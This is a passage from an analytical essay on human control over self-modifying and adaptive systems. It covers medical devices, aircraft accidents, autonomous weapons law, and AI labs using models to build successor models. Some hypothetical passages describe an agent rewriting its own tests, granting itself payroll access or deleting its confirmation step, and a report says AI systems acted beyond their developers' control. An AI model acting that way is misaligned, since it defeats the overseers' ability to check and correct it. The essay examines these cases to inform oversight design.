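- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. An annex to the Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant. This description is much like the predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviews for medical devices, but for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The authority to permit a modification then stays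 largely with the company that wants to make it, although regulators can investigate and fine the company later.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the rule Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose. But Article 14 doesn't give the overseer a right to approve modifications. Someone who oversees a hiring tool may be able to reject any recommendation and still have no say when the tool rewrites how it ranks applicants.

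Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The article doesn't mention systems that modify themselves, but since no other company has made the change, the duties presumably stay with the original provider.

The definitions in Article 3 have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In general, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, and a self-modifying system could make such a change itself.

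### Open-ended code rewriters

The database agent needs no permission under either regime, because it isn't a medical device and managing a company's files is probably not a high-risk use. A commentary in the National Law Review objects to sorting AI by intended use in this way. It suggests that firms instead classify systems by how independently they operate, and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. That approval requirement would cover the database agent whatever its customers used it for.

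But suppose a similar agent ran inside a medical device and could rewrite any part of its own code whenever doing so raised its score. The manufacturer could not write the kind of plan the FDA recommends, because "any code that raises the score" is not a limited list of specific modifications, and nobody could match each change to a suitable test beforehand. If the agent could also rewrite its tests, it would be changing the protocol, which generally requires a new submission.

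The exception in Article 43(4) would probably not help either, because such a permission doesn't describe the changes in detail. However, an unplanned change is substantial only if it also affects compliance or the system's purpose. Many of the agent's modifications would affect neither, but someone would have to determine which. An agent that modifies itself twice an hour would need 48 such judgements a day. The provider could automate them with a program that the agent can't edit, but that program would then determine which modifications needed a human decision.

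The manufacturer has a slower option that fits both regimes. It could let the agent rewrite itself freely in an isolated development environment, then choose one version, freeze it and submit it for assessment. The regulator would not have to predict the agent's modifications, because they would all have happened before the device reached a patient. However, the agent could not use what it learned from patients to improve the device between releases.

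### Whose control it should be

Both regimes give most of the authority to manufacturers and regulators, and much less to the patients and job applicants who live with the results. Calvert counts society, along with designers and regulators, among those who can control an automated system from a distance. But the people involved may want different modifications. A customer might want the database agent to stop asking questions, while the regulator wants it to ask more.

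Who should prevail depends partly on what the control is for. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argues that people who call for human control often fail to identify its purpose, and that institutions can't be designed well until that purpose is identified. She distinguishes five common purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability.

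Her distinctions help explain disagreements about who should approve a modification. If the purpose is safety, authority should go to whoever is best at spotting dangerous changes, and if an automatic checker does this better than a person, human approval may add nothing. If the purpose is accountability, a named person has to decide, even if the checker is more accurate. If the purpose is consent, the people affected have to agree themselves. The engineer can't consent for customers, even if she is right that they would be better off with version 13.

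Liu and Xu likewise separate the choice of values from the technical work. They think society, rather than programmers alone, should decide whether a self-driving car puts passengers or pedestrians first in a crash. For individual decisions, they recommend giving AI full authority over low-risk tasks, requiring human supervision for moderate-risk ones, and leaving high-risk decisions to people.

If a company applied that scale to self-modification, it would have to grade the modification instead of the task. Sorting files is a low-risk task, but a modification that lets the file sorter grant itself access to the payroll system is dangerous. Asking the public about every change would be as unreasonable as asking nobody. The public can set limits through legislation, a regulator can apply them to particular kinds of system, and the developer can decide on modifications within those limits.

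### Whether a competent developer is enough

Some people would let the developer decide which modifications to permit. A good developer knows the system better than any regulator and can repair a dangerous fault the same afternoon, whereas outside approval might delay the repair for months. The developer also has reason to be careful, because a bad modification could damage its reputation and drive customers away, and courts can make it pay for any harm.

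Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority gives this view some support. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the second act on the reasons that apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Most customers know little about updating software agents and would do worse if they tried to choose the modifications themselves. On Raz's account, the developer's competence can therefore give it the authority to choose for them.

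Raz also recognises matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. A surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs still has no right to perform it without consent. Similarly, being good at software does not entitle the developer to decide whether the database agent may read employees' private messages to identify redundant files. The argument from competence also depends on customers being able to tell whether the developer is competent, which is difficult when they never hear about the modifications.

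In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who use computational systems to exercise power over others generally need proper authority and must follow legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to establish that both conditions hold. A developer that modifies its system in secret fails this test, even if the modifications are good.

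A commentary in the National Law Review proposes letting firms choose their own technical controls, while regulators specify what must never happen, such as a system misleading the people who oversee it, and external reviewers confirm that firms follow their own safety practices. The proposal is modeled on finance, where broker-dealers must name the individuals who supervise their automated systems and can't escape liability by blaming the software. The named person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding of it to know when.

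This arrangement keeps much of the developer's speed, and it seems sufficient when customers know what they are agreeing to and can leave. It is weaker when the people affected never chose the system. If a welfare office uses a self-modifying program to decide who receives benefits, an applicant can't take her claim to a competitor. The legislature, or the public body that answers to it, should decide whether to change what counts as need, even if only the developer's engineers can write the change.

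## Comparison with medical devices, vehicles, aircraft and weapons

A person with diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump has usually chosen it and can switch it off in seconds, whereas an applicant for benefits may have no say over the program that assesses her and no way to avoid it. Automated insulin pumps and some aircraft controllers have adjusted themselves in use for years. They change far less about themselves than the database agent does, but people have tested them in trials, investigated their accidents and written rules for changing them.

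### Insulin pumps that set the dose

An automated insulin delivery system combines a pump with a sensor that measures glucose about every five minutes. An algorithm predicts the wearer's glucose and sets the dose. With most systems, she still has to enter her meals. Some algorithms also adapt over days, using her recent insulin use to re-estimate how much she needs.

*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) assigned 319 people who took insulin to either an automated system or their usual method. Over 13 weeks, the automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64%, while the other group's rose from 51% to 52%. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so the sensor alone can't explain the difference.

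The wearer often does best by leaving the pump alone. Injected insulin works for several hours, so if she adds a dose after a high reading, the pump may already have delivered insulin for the same reason. Her glucose can then fall dangerously low. Switching off the pump stops further doses but doesn't remove the insulin already in her body, and she has to eat sugar to counteract it. She resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver, who is ready to intervene but doesn't need to. Counting her interventions would be a poor measure of her control, because she intervenes least when the pump is working well.

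Some insulin pumps give the wearer less to adjust. The iLet starts from her body weight and calculates every dose itself. She enters only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller, and neither she nor her doctor can set the insulin rates. The Bionic Pancreas Research Group's 2022 trial followed 326 participants for 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. Severe low-glucose episodes occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with standard care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial had too few episodes to rule out a real increase.

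Some people with diabetes have taken more control over their insulin pumps than regulators would give them, by running open-source software that they install themselves and can alter. The manufacturer of a commercial pump needs the regulator's permission for significant changes to the algorithm, unless an approved change control plan covers them. In a 2022 trial of one open-source system by Burnside and colleagues, with 97 participants, users' blood glucose was in the target range for 14 percentage points more of the time than that of people whose pumps did not adjust automatically.

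### Brain stimulators with upper and lower limits

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day. An adaptive one also records brain activity through the electrodes and responds to rhythms in the beta range, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second. These rhythms tend to strengthen when the patient's movements become slow and stiff.

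In a simplified version of one such method, the clinician chooses two thresholds for beta activity, $\beta_{\text{low}}$ and $\beta_{\text{high}}$, and two limits on the current, $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$. If $A_t$ is the current at time $t$ and $r$ is the size of one step, then

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(A_t + r,\ A_{\max}) & \text{if } \beta_t > \beta_{\text{high}}, \\ \max(A_t - r,\ A_{\min}) & \text{if } \beta_t < \beta_{\text{low}}, \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

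The clinician can test both limits on the patient in the clinic. If the patient tolerates 2 and 3 milliamps, the clinician has a good idea of the worst the device can do between those limits, even though nobody can predict the current at a given moment. The clinician is approving a range of currents in advance, much as an employer might approve small purchases of stationery. To do this, the clinician needs to understand the effects of the current, but not exactly why stimulation works, which researchers still debate.

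The ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart and colleagues published in 2025, tested adaptive stimulation at home in 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. The main goal was for them to keep roughly as many hours of good movement, which 91% did with a two-threshold method and 79% did with a faster single-threshold method. Nearly everyone who reached the long-term phase chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Because the participants knew they were getting it, the trial is better evidence that people tolerate adaptive stimulation than that it improves on constant stimulation. In a blinded trial by Oehrn and colleagues (2024), adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time that patients spent with their most troublesome symptom, but the trial had only four patients. The FDA approved the system used in ADAPT-PD in February 2025.

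A patient can switch the stimulator off with a handheld controller, or return to constant stimulation if the clinician has set up that option. But switching it off may bring her symptoms back within minutes, a consequence the engineer at the database company doesn't face. Stimulation also makes some patients more impulsive or affects their mood. The device is then influencing the patient's judgement about whether to turn it down, and a relative or clinician may notice the problem before she does.

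### Brain–computer interfaces that learn with their users

A brain–computer interface uses a decoder, a program that translates brain activity into an action such as moving a cursor or writing a word. The recorded signals drift from day to day, so many decoders retrain during use. The user also learns, changing what she tries to do when the cursor misses.

Suppose she wants to move the cursor a distance $g$. Let $u$ be how strongly her brain activity expresses that intention, and $d$ the number by which the decoder multiplies it. The cursor moves

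$$y = d\,u\,g,$$

which is correct when $d\,u = 1$. If $d = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, an intended movement of 10 centimetres comes out as 5. Either the decoder or the user can fix this by doubling its own number. If both do so at once, the cursor moves 20 centimetres, and if both then halve their numbers, it is back to 5. Designers can prevent this by making one side adapt more slowly or by having the two take turns.

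Even when the cursor ends up in the right place, its movements don't show whether the user adapted to the decoder or the decoder to the user, since $d = 2$ with $u = 0.5$ gives the same result as $d = 1$ with $u = 1$. This matters little for responsibility when the cursor works, but if it selects the wrong button, neither the user nor the engineers may be able to tell whether she tried to do something different or the decoder had changed.

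Retraining also needs some record of what the user meant. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a decoder for a man whose paralysis had made his speech very hard to understand. It turned his attempts to speak into text, kept retraining as he used it, and got 97.5% of words right over more than eight months. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan et al., 2023) describes a way to produce the record automatically. The participant imagined writing by hand, a language model corrected the decoder's text, and the decoder retrained on the corrected version. Accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days without interruptions for recalibration.

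This works because most of what people write is fairly predictable. But if the participant writes an unusual surname and the language model replaces it with a common word, the decoder learns from a sentence he didn't write. Over time, such a decoder could get better at producing likely sentences but worse at producing the ones he intends. The language model now helps set the standard the decoder is trained to meet, much as the retrained judge could let a self-modifying system choose its own standard.

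A severely paralysed user may also have to use the altered decoder to object to the alteration. Designers could give her a separate way to stop it, such as eye movements if she can still make them. In the trials, researchers decide how the decoder may adapt and an ethics board approves the study, so the user consents to the method but rarely to individual updates.

### Cars that hand back control

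Driver assistance software usually stays the same during a drive and changes when the manufacturer sends an update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them new software that added warnings and checks to Autopilot. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall. Under the United Nations rules that Europe and Japan apply, an approval authority has to consider updates that affect features it has approved.

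The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level drivers choose a destination, at the tactical level they overtake or turn, and at the lowest level they operate the steering wheel and pedals. If a person controls a car whenever it responds to her at any level, then someone who types in an address and falls asleep controls the car. The tracking condition also requires the car to respond to her other relevant reasons and to those of people such as road designers and legislators.

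Suppose the car reaches roadworks that its software can't interpret and hands control to a driver who is watching a film. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, the mechanism to assess includes the driver as well as the car. The car's request for help seems to respond to her reasons, since she plans to arrive safely, but she can't respond to the roadworks yet. For several seconds, nothing in the mechanism tracks the reason to avoid the barrier, even though a human is officially driving. The takeover studies suggest that drivers often need more time to respond than the warning gives them.

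Designers can close the gap without requiring the driver to react faster. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop. A road authority could also fit the barriers with a signal that cars can read to reduce handovers, which would give people more control over the car even though they would do less of the driving.

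This is also why asking whether the driver is "in the loop" doesn't help much. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver does the same things however the loop is defined, but she is "in" it if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, and "on" it, as a supervisor, if it includes only the management of speed and distance.

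### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight controller, Honeywell's MH-96, that adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. A controller with too little gain responds weakly, and one with too much overcorrects and makes the aircraft oscillate.

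The right gain depends on the air. The force from a control surface is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $v$ is the aircraft's speed. If $K$ is the gain, the strength of the whole response is therefore roughly proportional to

$$K q.$$

To keep this constant, the controller has to lower its gain $K$ as $q$ rises. The MH-96 did so without measuring air conditions. It raised the gain until the aircraft was close to a small, rapid oscillation, then lowered the gain when the oscillation grew. In Koch's terms, the gain was the rule, the circuit that changed it was the modification mechanism, and the permitted amount of oscillation was the criterion.

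On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams took off in this aircraft on a flight that went wrong in stages:

1. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls.
2. Near the top of the flight, at about 266,000 feet, the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams probably misread an instrument that could show either roll or sideslip, and his corrections turned the aircraft further.
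3. At about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound, the aircraft entered a spin.
4. It came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, diving upside down at Mach 4.7.
5. The controller then began a large oscillation that drove its actuators to their limits. In that state it failed to lower its own gain, although the air was getting thicker.
6. The aircraft broke up at about 62,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

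Between 118,000 and 62,000 feet, the air becomes about 15 times denser. Even with the loss of speed, dynamic pressure would have risen roughly ninefold, so a controller gain that suited the start of the dive was far too high by the end. At the reported rate of descent, around 160,000 feet a minute, the dive lasted about 20 seconds. In that time Adams, who had just come out of a spin, would have had to work out that the controller was now the problem.

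The people on the ground could watch more calmly but had less information. Their displays didn't show the aircraft's heading, so when Adams radioed that he was in a spin, they had no direct way to confirm it. Investigators later recommended sending heading data to the control room.

The adaptive controller wasn't the only cause, since the aircraft probably wouldn't have been in that dive without the earlier disturbance and the misread instrument. But its failure at the end is a clear example of a self-adjusting mechanism that could no longer make the change that would have repaired the damage. This happened even though the controller adapted little more than a few numbers and couldn't alter the circuit that adapted them.

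### The Boeing 737 MAX

Adams had almost no time to respond when his controller failed. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed had switches that could have stopped the fault, but nobody had told the pilots in the first crash about the software causing it.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It followed a fixed rule and did not learn. If a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. When the pilots countered this with the trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

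Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a sensor fault triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who couldn't keep the nose up, and all 189 people on board died. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot in the cockpit helped them, and they cut power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely. Both crews could have cut the power, but whether they worked out that they should depended partly on who was in the cockpit.

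The Lion Air pilots didn't know which action would help. After their crash, Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reminded pilots to use the cut-out switches. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did so in March 2019, but it wasn't enough, because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

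Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US congressional committee wrote in its 2020 final report that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that he considered the result catastrophic. The committee also found serious gaps in how Boeing and the FAA shared information.

Those gaps concerned a change to MCAS, which in its original design could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who set the pilot training requirements did not know about the wider use when they made their decision. The FAA had formal authority over both the aircraft and the training, but that authority did little good when the officials were judging an earlier version. Regulators allowed the MAX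 to fly again from November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors, limited it to one activation per event, and ensured that pilots could always overpower it. Pilots also had to train for MCAS.

### Weapons under the American directive

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately avoided the word "control". A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch a weapon, even if nobody can redirect it afterwards. American officials have said that the appropriate level differs between weapons and situations.

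DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the department in effect already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it openly. He wants it to stop describing human involvement in terms of "loops", because those terms set no minimum quality for that involvement and lead people to overlook decisions that humans make earlier in the process.

He is probably right that the directive's reviews and tests provide some of what other people mean by meaningful control. But "appropriate" sets no threshold that an outsider could check compliance against, so the strength of the standard depends on the officials who apply it.

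The directive is more definite about changed systems. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change requires new verification and testing, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke something. Testers must also identify any new operating states and test them separately. The weapon may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially from those that officials approved.

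This rule suits changes that people make in a workshop. A weapon that modified its target recognition in flight could not return for testing before its next strike. To comply, the military would have to stop the weapon from modifying its target recognition outside a test programme.

### Weapons that change after launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross reaches a similar conclusion from the laws of war in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The user sets a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, but doesn't know exactly what will trigger a strike, or when or where.

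The law requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful. The ICRC argues that since nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to make that judgement in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out. She can do this only if tight limits on targets, area and time keep the number of possible outcomes small. She also judges the weapon as it is when she activates it, so if machine learning later changes how it works, it may strike in circumstances she never considered.

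The ICRC therefore regards such learning weapons as probably indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful already. As it did in 2021, it recommends a treaty banning any weapon whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its view of learning seems too broad, because a sensor that recalibrates itself for temperature also changes after launch, and this could make the weapon more predictable. The argument is much stronger for changes to how a weapon selects or attacks its targets, and the ICRC uses this narrower test when it says that states must review a weapon's legality again after such a change.

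Human control also depends on being able to stop the weapon. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, and that they can suspend an attack by defensive systems that shoot down missiles. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require a commander to use one that allows intervention, if feasible. Where a user can't monitor and deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

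Naval mines that explode on contact are an early, crude form of autonomous weapon, since the target ship sets them off and no person decides to attack it. A 1907 convention already required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. States tried restricting landmines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off. The ICRC concludes that bans work best when adopted before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers.

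### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that covers blinding lasers and some mines, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

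Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, puts support for binding rules at around 100 countries. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 midway through the conference. But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

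Early on 21 November, the conference reached a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Press reports describe this differently. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) refers to formal negotiations, while Khaama Press reports that countries failed to agree to start formal negotiations on a treaty. According to these reports, nothing guarantees a binding result.

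The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. According to ABC Color, it also argued that the matter had become more urgent during 2026 because AI systems had proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Three days after the conference, the Red Cross president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

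For now, a state that wants to field a self-modifying weapon must apply the existing laws of war and its own policy. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would restrict such a weapon directly, but the experts may recommend something weaker or fail to agree.

### What carries over to self-modifying software

ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, deactivation, reliability and conditions of use. These requirements are reasonable for the database agent too, but how much protection they give depends on whether the agent can change the parts that enforce them.

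Most of these devices adjust a quantity within a range that someone else has set. The brain stimulator can raise its current to 3 milliamps but can't change the limit, the threshold or the off switch. A small increase in current also tends to have a small effect, so a clinician who has tested both ends of the range has learned something about the middle. But deleting a single line of code from the agent's scaffold removed the confirmation step, while rewriting a thousand lines might only change how it displays files. Limiting the size of a modification therefore does little to limit its consequences.

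A limit on what the agent does is more like the limit on the stimulator. The company could set the database to block more than 50 deletions an hour, whatever the agent's code contains. This would limit the damage from an unexpected modification, as long as the agent couldn't change the database's rules. The 50 deletions could still include the only copy of something important.

Even a bounded quantity needs monitoring, because in the X-15 a gain that was safe at one altitude became dangerous at another within seconds. A similar precaution for the agent would be a separate program that detects when the agent's modifications stop helping and switches to a tested version that doesn't modify itself. Unlike the X-15's pilot, the engineer could usually let this switch happen automatically and work out the cause later.

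The lesson of the 737 MAX largely applies to self-modifying software, although MCAS never changed itself. MCAS needed a fresh approval and an updated manual when it gained new powers, and so would an agent. Both are harder to provide when the software writes the modification, because there may be no engineer who knows that there is something to report. A company could require the update process to hold back any version with new powers until someone has described those powers to the operators.

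The insulin trials offer some support for leaving a self-modifying system alone, because human corrections can make a good system worse. But the wearer's algorithm still works as it did in the trials, and the agent's customers can't assume that the agent is similarly unchanged.

The table compares the technologies on the four questions. For the two aircraft, it describes the situation at the time of the accidents.

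| Technology | What adapts | Who understands it | Who can intervene, and how fast | Who authorises changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | The dose and, in some systems, the estimate of the wearer's needs | Manufacturer; clinician and wearer know its usual effects | Wearer, in seconds, but injected insulin acts for hours | Regulator for the algorithm; clinician and wearer for any adjustable settings |
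| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Current, between fixed limits | Clinician knows the rule and tested effects; why stimulation works is partly unknown | Patient, in seconds, though symptoms may return | Regulator for the device; clinician for thresholds and limits |
| Brain–computer interface | Decoder and user together | Researchers know the training method; neither they nor the user can always tell which side changed | User or researchers; a paralysed user may need a separate stop signal | Researchers, under an approved study |
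| Driver assistance | Little during a drive; software between drives | Manufacturer; drivers often overestimate it | Driver, in seconds if attentive and much later if not | Manufacturer, subject to recall or an approval authority |
| X-15 adaptive controller | Gain | Its engineers; pilot and ground staff lacked a clear picture during the accident | Pilot, with about 20 seconds in the final dive | NASA and the Air Force |
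| Boeing 737 MAX (MCAS) | Nothing by itself; Boeing expanded its power during design | Boeing; pilots had not been told of it before the first crash | Pilots, in seconds if they recognised the fault, but manual recovery could fail at high speed | Boeing and the FAA, some of whose officials had outdated information |
| Autonomous weapons | Usually nothing after launch; learning weapons could change how they select targets | Developers and reviewers; the user doesn't know the exact target | Usually a supervisor, though some weapons act too fast or can't be recalled | The state, through testing and legal review; no dedicated treaty |

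## AI systems that help build their successors

Unlike the machines in the table, models at the leading AI companies now help to design their successors. They write much of the code for training and testing the next models and carry out some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached this point, and OpenAI does not claim to have done so.

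### Controlling a step or only approving it

When Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes training code, the code shapes a different model that the company trains later, so Claude does not modify itself. If any system is modifying itself here, it is the company together with its models. The staff are then part of that system, and meaningful human control depends on whether they decide on its changes or merely approve them.

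Suppose Claude proposes a change that would make the next model faster but its written reasoning harder to read. A researcher who notices this and can reject the change controls that step. But if she has forty more changes waiting and approves every one that passes its tests, her review has no effect on which code goes in.

### How much of the work the models do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines in production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other programs instead of people.

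Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research examined an earlier claim of 90% by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and concluded that it was true of a minority of teams and that AI's share of merged code across the company was more like 50%.

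The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show who made the decisions. Claude would have written all of the code whether an engineer specified the program in detail and checked every line, or only asked for a fix and merged whatever came back.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index that comes closer to measuring who directs the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale the index uses, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

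Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A new version of the grader could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could detect this by having the old and new graders rate the same tasks.

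OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

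The number of human interventions is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic found in a study of its coding tool that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that people intervened less because Claude needed less help. Without it, the fall in interventions could mean that they had stopped checking.

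### The choices that people still make

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. If people keep making these decisions, and make them well, they may control the direction of the research without following every step.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much AI agents can do between such choices. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and used about $18,000 of computing.

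The method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so in Koch's terms the agents worked under an evaluation criterion that someone else had set.

Models may also be getting better at choosing a research direction. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Anthropic had picked these moments because there was room to improve on the human choice, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20%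 of the time. This evidence suggests that people still improve the research by choosing what to investigate, apart from any control they gain by doing so.

### How much faster the work goes

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

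Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, which describes how the slower parts of a process limit its overall speed. If coding takes up a share $p$ of a researcher's time and becomes $k$ times faster, her work as a whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 8$, she works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double her speed. The other half of her work now takes 89% of her time. That half includes choosing experiments and checking what agents have done, so a company that wants to go faster has the most to gain from shortening the steps where people exercise control.

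Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3, so the estimate is too uncertain to establish a sustained doubling. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly through the help AI gave researchers. It did not think AI could yet make highly significant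 contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

### More code than people can review

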